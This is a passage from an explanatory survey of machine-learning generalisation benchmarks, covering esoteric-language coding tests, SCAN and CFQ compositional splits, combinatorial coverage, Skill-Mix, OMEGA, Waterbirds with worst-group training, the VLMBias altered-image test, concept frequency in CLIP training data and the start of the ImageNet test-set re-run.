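| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 41.8% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 50.8% | 11.3% |

Kimi K2.5 scored within 2 points of GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified but 88 points below it in the esoteric languages. The agents ran on different harnesses, but this probably explains little of the gap. When Sharma and colleagues moved GPT-5.4 and Opus to the harness Kimi used, each solved only one or two fewer problems per language.

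They conclude that unfamiliar languages reveal differences in ability that ordinary coding tests hide. That seems right, but the six agents rank in almost the same order on Terminal-Bench, so much of the difference may come from general skill at long tasks with tools rather than from familiarity with the language.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to help the weaker agents. Written advice to use generators made little difference, but a library of working helper code, with no solutions to any of the problems, raised Sonnet's score in Brainfuck from 12 problems to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini's from 5 to 53. With the library, both could evidently solve most of the problems, so their earlier low scores don't mean they couldn't work in Brainfuck at all.

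With the same library, Haiku 4.5 went from solving 4 problems to only 7, and extra test runs didn't help it either. But it solved 65 of the 80 problems in Whitespace, the language in which every model in the first study scored zero.

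## Test sets built from unseen combinations of familiar parts

In EsoLang-Bench, even the individual commands were unfamiliar. Another kind of test takes only parts that a model has practised and combines them in new ways. For example, a model that has learned "walk", "jump" and "walk twice" should be able to work out "jump twice". Neural networks from 2017 to 2019 often scored below 20% on such tests after scoring nearly 100% on familiar kinds of combination. Later methods reached 95% or more on some of the same tests, but it is less clear how well language models combine skills they learned separately.

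As with the constraints in IFEval, there are soon so many possible combinations that most are missing from any benchmark, and often from the training data too.

### SCAN and the word "jump"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, an artificial language of simple commands, each of which a model has to translate into a sequence of actions. The language has 13 words and allows 20,910 commands.

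| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which were then a standard design for machine translation, only on SCAN commands. In the random split, they trained on 80% of the commands and tested on the rest, and the best network got 99.8% right. A network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of new ones right.

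In the next experiment, the training set contained "jump" only by itself, along with every command that used "walk", "run" or "look" instead. The test set contained the longer commands with "jump", and the best network got 1.2% of these right.

Nothing in the training set showed that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". The networks had seen "jump" often, in about 10% of the training presentations, and "jump twice" is no harder than "walk twice", since the two have the same structure. Lake and Baroni therefore added a few longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3% with 8 added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks could learn to use the word, but they needed many more examples than someone who had grasped the rule.

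When Lake and Baroni instead withheld commands that combined "turn left" with other words from training, the best network scored 90.3%. The action LTURN also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it in many contexts. Even so, one network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

In another split, networks were trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on commands that need more. The best score was 20.8%. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that this split also leaves a combination of words out of training. A command such as "walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions, so the pattern never appears in training, but about 80% of the test commands contain it.

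*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni also criticised their own splits in a later paper with a colleague. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), they tested networks on new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right". They found more evidence of systematic generalisation than before, but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

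### How CFQ measures new combinations

Withholding one word is an arbitrary choice. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), Keysers, Schärli and colleagues at Google developed a general method for choosing what to withhold and used it to build a benchmark called CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions). The model has to translate each of 239,357 questions, mostly about films, people and companies, into a database query.

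The method divides each question into atoms, which are its basic parts, and compounds, which are combinations of atoms. Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" The test questions could then be "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which combine the same atoms into new compounds.

In CFQ, the atoms are the 443 rules of the program that generated the questions, and the compounds are groups of rules that the program applied together. Keysers and colleagues give less weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside one larger compound, to avoid double counting.

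To compare a training set with a test set, let $p_k$ be the share of atom or compound $k$ in the training set and $q_k$ its share in the test set. The divergence between the two sets is

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha} \times q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

The measure is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for atoms, which treats the two sets alike, and to 0.1 for compounds. The small exponent gives even a rare compound in the training set a lot of weight, so the measure depends mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all.

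### An example with red cubes and blue balls

Suppose the training set has equal numbers of red cubes and blue balls, and the test set has equal numbers of red balls and blue cubes. The atoms are red, blue, cube and ball. Each makes up a quarter of the atoms in both sets, so the atom divergence is

$$D_A = 1 - 4 \times (0.25^{0.5} \times 0.25^{0.5}) = 1 - 4 \times 0.25 = 0$$

The compounds are the four combinations of colour and shape. Each has a share of one half in one set and zero in the other, so every product in the sum is zero and the compound divergence is

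$$D_C = 1 - 0 = 1$$

Now suppose 1% of the training items are red balls and blue cubes, in equal numbers. The compound divergence falls to

$$D_C = 1 - 2 \times (0.005^{0.1} \times 0.5^{0.9}) \approx 0.37$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, it would have been 0.90. The lower value makes sense if a few examples of a combination are enough to learn from, although the networks trained on "jump" needed more.

The original example also shows the problem with raising the divergence all the way to 1. If every red thing in training is a cube, a learner with no prior knowledge can't tell whether "red" refers to the colour or the shape. It could fail the test without having made any mistake. The training set would need some other combinations, such as red pyramids and green cubes, to show which meaning is correct.

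### Searching for the hardest split

Keysers and colleagues used a search program to divide the CFQ questions. It starts with empty training and test sets and adds questions to each in turn. At each step it picks a question that keeps the two divergences as close as possible to their targets, and sometimes it removes one. Because the program makes some choices at random, it can produce many different splits.

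For the main test, Keysers and colleagues aimed for the highest compound divergence possible with an atom divergence of at most 0.02. The three resulting splits have compound divergences of about 0.7, and each has roughly 96,000 training questions and 12,000 test questions. The team did the same for SCAN. The table shows the average accuracy of three kinds of network.

| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, maximum divergence |
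|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

The Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, has an 81-point score gap on CFQ, which is too large to be due to chance on 12,000 questions. Contamination is not a concern either, since the networks started from random values and learned only from the training set.

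The test questions were somewhat longer than the training questions, which may have made them harder. To check this, Keysers and colleagues compared accuracy across many splits. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for only 11% to 22%. Accuracy can still differ a lot between splits with similar divergence. The three networks scored between 29% and 37% on the first of the maximum-divergence splits, well above their averages.

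The most common mistake was to leave out part of the question. For example, the best network ignored the word "female" when asked which female Spanish film producer was someone's spouse.

### How the scores rose

Scores on the CFQ splits rose quickly over the next three years. Most of the figures below come from *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the last method.

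| Method | Average on CFQ, maximum divergence |
|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch | 17.9% |
| T5-3B, already trained on general text | 49.5% |
| T5-3B with a simpler intermediate query format | 83.9% |
| LeAR, a specialised design for learning grammar | 90.9% |
| Codex with dynamic least-to-most prompting | 95.0% |

The simpler query format alone raised T5-3B's score by 34 points. Many of that model's errors therefore came from writing the queries, so a low score on new combinations does not by itself show that a model misunderstood the question.

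Training on general text helped much more on some splits than on others. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) reports that T5-11B scored 98.3% on SCAN's "jump" split, but 9.1% on the maximum-divergence splits and 2.0% on the length split. T5's training text included a great deal of English in which "jump" is used like "walk", so the combinations in the "jump" split were hardly new to it.

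Least-to-most prompting has the model break a problem into simpler ones and solve them in order. For "look around right thrice and walk twice", the model first translates "look right", then "look around right", and so on. It scored 99.7% on SCAN with 14 worked examples. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025), chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning, scored 16%.

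But prompting is a different test from the original. The worked examples in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) include "jump left" and "jump right thrice". They also abbreviate repeated actions with a multiplication sign, so the model doesn't have to produce long sequences.

For CFQ, Drozdov and colleagues wrote a series of prompts that made OpenAI's Codex analyse the grammar of each question. Their program then searched a pool of 1,000 worked examples and chose 4 to 35 that matched the question's parts. This method got 94.4% right on 500 questions from the first split. Prompting with plain worked examples and taking a vote over 16 answers got 80.8%. That is more than twice what the networks of 2019 scored on the same split, so most of the improvement over those networks came from the stronger model.

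Codex may have seen CFQ questions in its training data. Drozdov and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain their result, because prompting with plain examples did worse and their method has to translate intermediate questions that are not in the dataset. This is a reasonable argument about the 14 points their method gained over plain examples, but a weaker one about the 80 points scored with plain examples alone.

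### Falling back on familiar fragments

In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) looked at what models do when they fail. They trained two versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on several of these benchmarks. Both versions learned to imitate correct answers, and one also had reinforcement learning with a reward based on its whole answer.

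One analysis of CFQ and a benchmark of geography questions divided each wrong answer into runs of three tokens and discarded any that also occurred in the correct answer. The remaining runs were more common in the training data when the answer came from the imitation-trained model. That model tended to use a familiar pattern where the question required a new one.

Reinforcement learning raised Llama's average on the CFQ splits from 81.1% to 83.9% and roughly doubled its score on SCAN's length split, from 11.9% to 23.4%. But when Fu and Liu allowed ten attempts per command, Llama solved about 24% with or without the training. The training mostly made Llama more likely to give correct answers it could already produce some of the time.

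### A dispute over compound divergence

In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) argue that the variety of the training data matters more than compound divergence. They used COGS, a benchmark in which a model translates sentences into logical formulas. In its training sentences, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur only as the object of a verb. One part of the test uses such phrases as the subject, as in "The pizza in the oven burned."

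A small Transformer got 1.7% of these sentences right. Moisio and colleagues then added other kinds of noun phrase to the training sentences, including ones with adjectives and relative clauses, but they never put the phrase type from the test in subject position. Accuracy rose to about 70%, and to 92.4% when they added two invented kinds of phrase. Adding more sentences of the kinds already in the training set made no difference.

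In a similar experiment with SCAN, more varied training data raised both accuracy and compound divergence, whereas Keysers and colleagues had found that accuracy fell as compound divergence rose. Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is "too vague" for general use, because it rises both when the test becomes more novel and when the training data becomes more varied.

The two results are compatible because Keysers and colleagues kept atom divergence below 0.02, while in the new experiment it rose along with compound divergence. Higher compound divergence did predict lower accuracy within one dataset when atom divergence was kept low, but it cannot be used to compare difficulty across datasets.

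### Counting untested combinations

A program may work with each setting turned on alone and crash only when two particular settings are on together. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and elsewhere therefore developed software testing methods that ensure a set of tests includes every pair of settings, or every group of three.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies this idea to data, with the features of each item in place of settings. A $t$-way combination is a choice of values for $t$ of the features. If $D^t$ is the set of these combinations that appear in the data and $U^t$ is the set of all valid ones, the $t$-way coverage is

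$$CC^t = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

where the bars stand for the number of combinations in a set. A second measure gives the share of the test set's combinations that are missing from the training set:

$$SDCC^t = \frac{|D^t_{\text{test}} \setminus D^t_{\text{train}}|}{|D^t_{\text{test}}|}$$

This is 0 if the training set contains all the combinations in the test set and 1 if it contains none.

Suppose the cubes and balls also come in two sizes. There are then 12 possible pairs of values, such as "small and red", and 8 possible triples. A training set with a small red cube, a small blue ball, a large red ball and a large blue cube contains all 12 pairs but only 4 of the triples, so its two-way coverage is 100% and its three-way coverage is 50%. If the other four objects make up the test set, all of its triples are new but none of its pairs are, so whether the test counts as new depends on $t$.

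Unlike compound divergence, coverage ignores frequency, so a pair that occurs once in a million training items counts as covered. Coverage is therefore better for finding pairs that are missing entirely than pairs that are rare, but it is easy to calculate. The counts of constraint pairs given earlier for IFEval are an example of a coverage measure.

Researchers have used the second measure for several purposes. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses it to compare labelled with unlabelled data, which can help in choosing what to label next. It also cites earlier work in which a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) is about predicting a classifier's errors from such measures.

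### Skill-Mix

Outsiders can't count the combinations in private training data. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) gets around this with a counting argument. It lists 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. Each test item pairs a random topic with $k$ random skills, and the model has to write a few sentences on the topic that illustrate every skill.

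With $N$ skills and $T$ topics, the number of possible items is

$$T \times \binom{N}{k}$$

This list gives about 17 million combinations when $k$ is 3 and 7.9 billion when $k$ is 5. A short text on one of these topics is so unlikely to use five given skills by chance that most of the combinations probably never appear in the training data.

Combining three skills was already too much for most models, but GPT-4 performed reasonably well with five. Yu and colleagues estimate that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills, and more than half with six, combined the skills in a way that was absent from its training data. Both estimates depend on how common each skill is in ordinary text.

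Scores also seemed to depend on how common the skills were. When Yu and colleagues removed 17 skills that occur often in web text, the test became much harder for most models. The rarer skills may also be harder to illustrate.

Several models that ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a popular leaderboard did worse than it on Skill-Mix. Yu and colleagues suspect "cramming for the leaderboard", a form of overfitting in which models are trained on data that resembles the leaderboard's tests. However, the leaderboard mostly tested knowledge and reasoning, while Skill-Mix tests writing, so the models may have had different strengths.

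### Skills learned apart

Unlike Skill-Mix, *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) controlled what models had practised, using mathematics problems generated from 40 templates, each requiring one main method. It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two skills separately, then tested it on problems that need both.

The training worked well for most of the separate skills. On one kind of problem about rotating polygons, accuracy rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. On the combined problems, it usually rose by about 6 points or less, though it rose by 7.5 and 15 points for two pairs of skills. Those gains shrank or disappeared when Sun and colleagues replaced the skills in those pairs with related ones, so they conclude that the skills have to be closely aligned.

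Some of the combined problems require more than a combination. In one example, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the real roots of a polynomial. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, which factor as follows:

$$x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1 = (x^2 + 1)(x^3 - 1)$$
$$x^4 - 3x^2 - 4 = (x^2 + 1)(x^2 - 4)$$

The answer is $x^2 + 1$, which has no real roots. A model that found the real roots of both polynomials, as it had practised, would get 1 for the first and 2 and −2 for the second, and might conclude that they have no common factor. The lack of improvement on this pair is therefore only weak evidence that the model can't combine what it knows.

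Other studies join problems in a chain, so that the answer to one is needed for the next. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on chains of two problems and tested them on chains of three. The results suggest that what the models learned carried over to the longer chains.

*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that models need some practice with combinations. Its models learned first from worked solutions, then through reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains when the worked solutions included chains of two, but brought no improvement when they included only single problems, even though the model could solve the separate steps. The paper notes a tension with a study by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

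The results are mostly consistent with each other if models learn to combine skills by training on examples that combine them. OMEGA gave its model no such examples, and *Composition-RL* gave its model many.

A model may also fail to combine skills because a skill has become tied to a position in the text. This apparently happened to some of the skills in *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), which trained small models on separate skills and then had one skill follow another. The first skill stopped working in 68 of 81 cases, but it usually failed even when the researchers added no second skill and only shifted the numbers that tell the model where each token is. After they trained the skills to tolerate such interruptions, a short shift did little harm in 15 of 18 cases.

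Nearly all of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they show what a small model gains from a particular kind of training. Leading systems now prove major theorems, which requires many skills at once.

### What counts as a part, and as new

All these methods require someone to decide what the parts are. This is easy in SCAN and CFQ, because a program built each item from known rules, but ordinary text and photographs don't come with a list of parts. One researcher might treat "greatest common divisor" as a single skill, while another might separate whole numbers from polynomials and say the OMEGA problem requires a new skill instead of a new combination of familiar ones.

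An unseen combination can also be equivalent to one in the training set. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) tested Gemma3-1B on unseen sequences of operations. Accuracy was high when the test sequences were equivalent to training sequences and low when none of them were.

Many combinations are also meaningless or pointless. The CFQ program could produce questions such as "Was Strange Days directed by a female person whose gender is female?" Keysers and colleagues wrote rules to filter these out and dropped any question that nothing in the database could satisfy. Measuring coverage also requires deciding which combinations are valid, because only those count in the denominator. If impossible combinations are included, coverage looks worse than it is, and a test built from the uncovered combinations will contain items that no model should be expected to answer.

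For large language models, the hardest part is establishing that a combination is new. A researcher who fine-tunes a model knows what was in the fine-tuning data, but usually not what was in the pretraining data. CFQ has been public since 2019, so its "unseen" questions may well be in later models' training data. The counting argument in Skill-Mix avoids this problem for the test as a whole, although it can't show that any particular combination is new. The argument also fails if developers generate practice texts from the test's list of skills and topics, so Yu and colleagues released only 10 of each.

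## Images that break common associations

Some things nearly always appear together in photographs, such as ducks and water, or dogs and four legs. A model can often give the right answer by relying on these associations, and you can't tell this from its average score if the test has few exceptions. An image classifier from 2019 averaged 97% accuracy on a set of bird pictures, but only 60% on the group where it did worst. In 2025, five leading models averaged 17% on questions about pictures with an altered detail, such as a dog with a fifth leg. By spring 2026, the best reported score on that test was 81%.

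### Birds on the wrong background

Researchers can control which things appear together by assembling pictures from separate parts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds to make a dataset called Waterbirds. A model must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull, or a landbird. The background is either water (an ocean or lake) or land (a forest).

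In the 4,795 training pictures, 95% of each kind of bird had the matching background. This produces four groups of roughly these sizes:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,500 | 180 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,060 |

A gull in a forest is therefore a rare compound of common atoms, the kind of case that compound divergence measures.

The test set had half of each kind of bird on each background, so that the rare groups had enough pictures to measure accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues then averaged accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its share of the training set. ResNet50, a standard image network, averaged 97.3% after ordinary training, but its accuracy on the group where it did worst, called worst-group accuracy, was 60.0%. Waterbirds on land count for 1.2% of the average, so raising accuracy on them from 60% to 100% would add less than half a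 point.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the right answer. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the average loss of whichever group was doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \ \max_{g} \ \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

$\theta$ is the network's parameters, $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in group $g$, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are a picture and its label. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high loss, so that pictures in those groups affect training more.

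This objective has little effect on a network that can fit every training picture perfectly, because the loss is then almost zero in every group, including the worst one. The network may have learned the background rule for most of the pictures and memorised the roughly 240 exceptions.

Strong regularisation limits how closely a network can fit its training data. Sagawa and colleagues tried making the usual penalty on large parameters 10,000 times larger and, separately, stopping training after one pass through the data instead of 300. Under either limit, the network can't fit every picture, and the training objective determines which ones it gets wrong.

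| Training on Waterbirds | Objective | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Average loss | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Standard | Worst group's loss | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | Average loss | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Strong penalty | Worst group's loss | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass | Average loss | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| One pass | Worst group's loss | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The new objective raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points on Waterbirds even without strong regularisation, although Sagawa and colleagues write that it brought no improvement under that condition. Their statement does hold for their two other datasets.

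Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15 points lower in testing than in training, while accuracy on the largest was only 1 point lower. Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant, made training put more weight on small groups. This raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy to 93.7%.

The same kind of network can classify these birds, so difficulty can't explain most of the original gap. The 6.7% is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so the network was probably using the background. The imbalance in the training set may account for part of the low score. More than three-quarters of the training pictures show landbirds, so uncertain predictions would tend to be "landbird" whatever the background.

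The simpler method of sampling equally from all four groups during training did almost as well, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for the new objective in the same series of runs. But on a dataset of sentence pairs, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, while the new objective gained 11 points.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The association was artificial. Sagawa and colleagues also chose their settings using a validation set with balanced backgrounds, which a developer with only skewed data would not have.

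### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

People now ask questions about pictures mostly with vision-language models, which accept both text and images. These models have learned from text and photographs that dogs have four legs and that the Adidas logo has three stripes. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such knowledge overrides what a picture shows.

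The VLMBias team made the animal pictures by having one model list 100 well-known animals and another draw each from the side, then add a leg. People checked the results and kept 91 animals with a clearly visible extra leg. The team altered logos in a similar way and used code to draw flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. The full test has 1,392 images, including each picture at three sizes. The image generators had the same problem as the models under test. When asked for an Audi logo with five rings, one generator often drew the usual four.

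The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The table gives the average results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

| Pictures | Correct answers | Answers that fit the usual version |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2% | 94% |
| Logos | 6% | 93% |
| Flags | 9% | 89% |
| Chess pieces | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards | 2% | 93% |
| Optical illusions | 51% | 49% |
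| Patterned grids | 22% | 43% |
| Average | 17% | 76% |

The illusions row combines original and altered illusions. The models scored 24% on the altered ones alone, and using that score instead would lower the overall average to about 13%.

Asking the models to look again made little difference. Telling them to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the visible image raised the average by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check their answer raised it by 2.7 points.

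### Reliance on the usual answer, or poor counting?

All five models scored 100% on unaltered pictures, so Vo and colleagues attribute the errors on altered pictures to prior knowledge. But a model that answers "four" for every dog also scores 100% on ordinary dogs, whether or not it can count legs. *PriVE-Bench*, introduced in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), also uses the original picture to check that a question is answerable. That check has the same weakness whenever the usual answer is correct for the original.

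Other experiments by Vo and colleagues help to separate two causes of error, defaulting to the usual answer and miscounting. They gave models labelled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, along with a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, although the hint itself ruled out the usual answer. o4-mini mostly stopped answering "four", with its share of usual answers falling from 97% to 13%, but it still miscounted, and its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%.

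Removing the backgrounds had a similarly mixed effect. Usual answers fell by 41 points on average, but correct answers rose by only 21 points. Other wrong answers accounted for the rest.

Vo and colleagues also examined a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. Its vision component turns a picture into numbers, and its language component writes the answer. A simple classifier trained on those numbers could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. The full model was right 50% of the time and answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. The language component apparently received the information but did not use it. However, the classifier may have learned to detect traces of the image editing instead of the extra leg. The full model also scored only 66% at telling four plain rectangles from five, so it counted poorly even without a misleading association.

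Training can help with both problems. Molmo-72B is an open model that can mark the position of each object it counts. It got 90% of the animal questions right when it used this ability, but it used the ability for only about half of all the counting questions.

The low scores of 2025 therefore came from both poor counting and reliance on usual answers, in proportions that varied between models and tasks. The scores were too low and too consistent for chance to explain. Across five runs, each of the two models tested varied by less than a point in average accuracy.

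### Scores in 2026

The results page for ByteDance's *Seed2.0*, a family of models from 2026, includes VLMBias alongside two tests of visual reasoning in science and mathematics.

| Model | VLMBias | MMMU-Pro | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Lite, April version | 80.6 | 78.4 | 89.8 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 | 78.2 | 88.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5 | 82.5 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.1 | 80.4 | 87.5 |
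| GPT-5.4 | 42.8 | 79.2 | 90.6 |

The best of the original five models scored 20%, and GPT-5 scored 31% later in 2025. The failure is therefore no longer typical of leading models, though it hasn't disappeared. GPT-5.4 is within a point of Seed2.0 Lite on the two reasoning tests but 38 points behind it on VLMBias, so models with similar scores on common visual tests can still differ greatly on altered pictures.

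ByteDance reports only overall scores and does not explain the rise. Models may have become better at counting or at inspecting details. Developers could also have trained on altered pictures, since Vo and colleagues published their images and code. Testing on new images with different animals, logos and kinds of alteration would help to distinguish these explanations.

### How often a concept appears in training

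An object can also be rare in the training data without looking strange. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how accuracy depends on the number of training pictures of a concept. They mainly studied CLIP, a type of model trained on captioned web images. CLIP can label a photograph by choosing the best match from captions such as "a photo of a goldfish". Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on that particular labelling task, though its training data may include many pictures of goldfish.

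The team collected 4,029 concepts from 27 tests and searched five training datasets for them. A picture counted towards a concept only if the caption mentioned it and an image-tagging model also detected it. For zero-shot classification, accuracy followed roughly

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

where $f$ is the number of matching pictures, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and test. Each tenfold increase in pictures therefore adds about the same number of points. If $b$ were 10 points, a concept with 1,000 pictures and 50% accuracy would need 10,000 pictures to reach 60% and 100,000 to reach 70%. Razeghi and colleagues had found a similar dependence on frequency in arithmetic.

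Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on common concepts only because the training data contains more near-copies of those concepts' test pictures. They took a training set of 200 million pictures and removed the 50 million most similar to the test pictures. Accuracy fell substantially, but models still did better on concepts that were more common in the training data. This pattern also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions with a different mix of concepts.

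More than two-thirds of the concepts in the study hardly ever appeared in the datasets, and the same ones tended to be rare in every dataset. The team built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models scored lower on it than on ImageNet, the standard test for labelling photographs, by up to 20 points. The gap was smaller for larger models.

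Some of that gap may come from difficulty, because a tropical kingbird is easy to confuse with other kingbirds. The synthetic data helps answer this objection only if different concepts are rare in it. Udandarao and colleagues also cite supporting evidence from Parashar and colleagues' concurrent study of rare concepts in another large web dataset.

### When the usual answer is the best guess

Relying on associations is often sensible. Almost every dog has four legs, so someone who glimpses a dog behind a fence should assume it does too.

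The Waterbirds numbers make it possible to say how strong the evidence should be before a model overrules the association. Let $W$ and $L$ stand for waterbird and landbird. If the bird's appearance and the background are independent for each kind of bird, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(W \mid \text{bird, land})}{P(L \mid \text{bird, land})} = \frac{P(\text{bird} \mid W)}{P(\text{bird} \mid L)} \times \frac{P(\text{land} \mid W)}{P(\text{land} \mid L)} \times \frac{P(W)}{P(L)}$$

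In the training set, the second factor on the right is 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19, and the third is about 1 to 3.3. The bird's appearance must therefore favour "waterbird" by more than about 60 to 1 for that to be the better answer. A clear view of a gull would easily exceed that ratio, but a blurred shape might not. If it doesn't, "landbird" is the best guess, as long as the model is used on the same mix of pictures as in the training set.

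If backgrounds are evenly mixed in use, the second factor becomes 1, and a model that still applies the old ratio will make avoidable mistakes. Relying on the association is also a mistake when the picture is clear enough to show the answer. Vo and colleagues showed animal pictures to 78 people for different lengths of time. Those who saw an altered animal for 0.2 seconds counted its legs correctly half the time, and about a third of their answers were the animal's usual number of legs. With two seconds, 94% of answers were correct.

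People relied less on the usual answer as the evidence improved, but the models hardly changed. Tripling the width and height of the pictures raised the models' average accuracy only from 15% to 18%. The comparison with people is rough because enlarging a picture may add little detail.

The consequences of a mistake also matter. Someone checking shoes for counterfeit logos needs to find the rare fourth stripe, so a model that always answers "three" would be useless to them even if it were right about nearly every shoe.

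### Shortcuts nobody thought to label

Worst-group accuracy can reveal a shortcut only if someone has labelled the relevant groups. Sagawa and colleagues suspected that networks would use the background, so they recorded it for every picture. If the network had relied on the lighting instead, all four groups could have included both kinds of lighting, and the worst-group score might still have been high.

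Imperfect labels can still help. In an experiment on hair colour in celebrity photographs, the team replaced the relevant label, gender, with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant labels. Worst-group accuracy was 79%, compared with 87% with the gender label and 38% for ordinary training with the same strong penalty. But each added yes-or-no label doubles the number of groups. This experiment had 64, and with more labels, a dataset the size of Waterbirds would soon have many groups with no pictures.

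A developer without group labels can instead train on the weighting of the pictures that gives the highest loss, with a limit on how much each picture can count. If no picture can count for more than 20 times its normal weight, this weighting uses only the 5% of pictures with the highest loss. Looking for what high-loss pictures have in common, such as a forest behind every misclassified gull, can also help the developer find unknown groups. These pictures should be held out from training, because a network that has memorised its training set has almost no loss on it.

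The worst 5% will also include blurred and mislabelled pictures. Sagawa and colleagues warn that training on such broad sets of mixtures can prepare a model for implausible worst cases. A person therefore still has to judge which mistakes form a meaningful group.

This search can't find a case that is missing from the data. A large collection of ordinary photographs may not contain a single five-legged dog, so someone has to make the image. The pipeline behind the ContraSense dataset, from *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), partly automates this. The researchers chose five kinds of violation, such as an object in the wrong setting or at an impossible size. The pipeline picks from these at random and has a language model work out the scene.

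## The ImageNet re-run: scores fell but the order of models held

Image models can score lower on new pictures even when nothing in them is unusual. In 2019, researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new one. The models stayed in almost the same order, which is hard to explain if years of tuning had overfitted them to the old test and inflated their scores. Later work traced most of the drop to slightly harder pictures. Chatbot rankings are less dependable, because developers train on different data and some can test many versions and publish the best.

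### Rebuilding two image tests

Recht and colleagues first tried this with CIFAR-10, a test with ten classes of very small pictures. Models lost 4 to 10 points in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to more models and to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Researchers had been competing on both tests for almost ten years.

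For CIFAR-10, the team drew 2,000 new pictures from the same collection as the originals and matched the originals' mix of search keywords within each class. Paid students had labelled the original pictures, so two graduate students on the team labelled the new ones.

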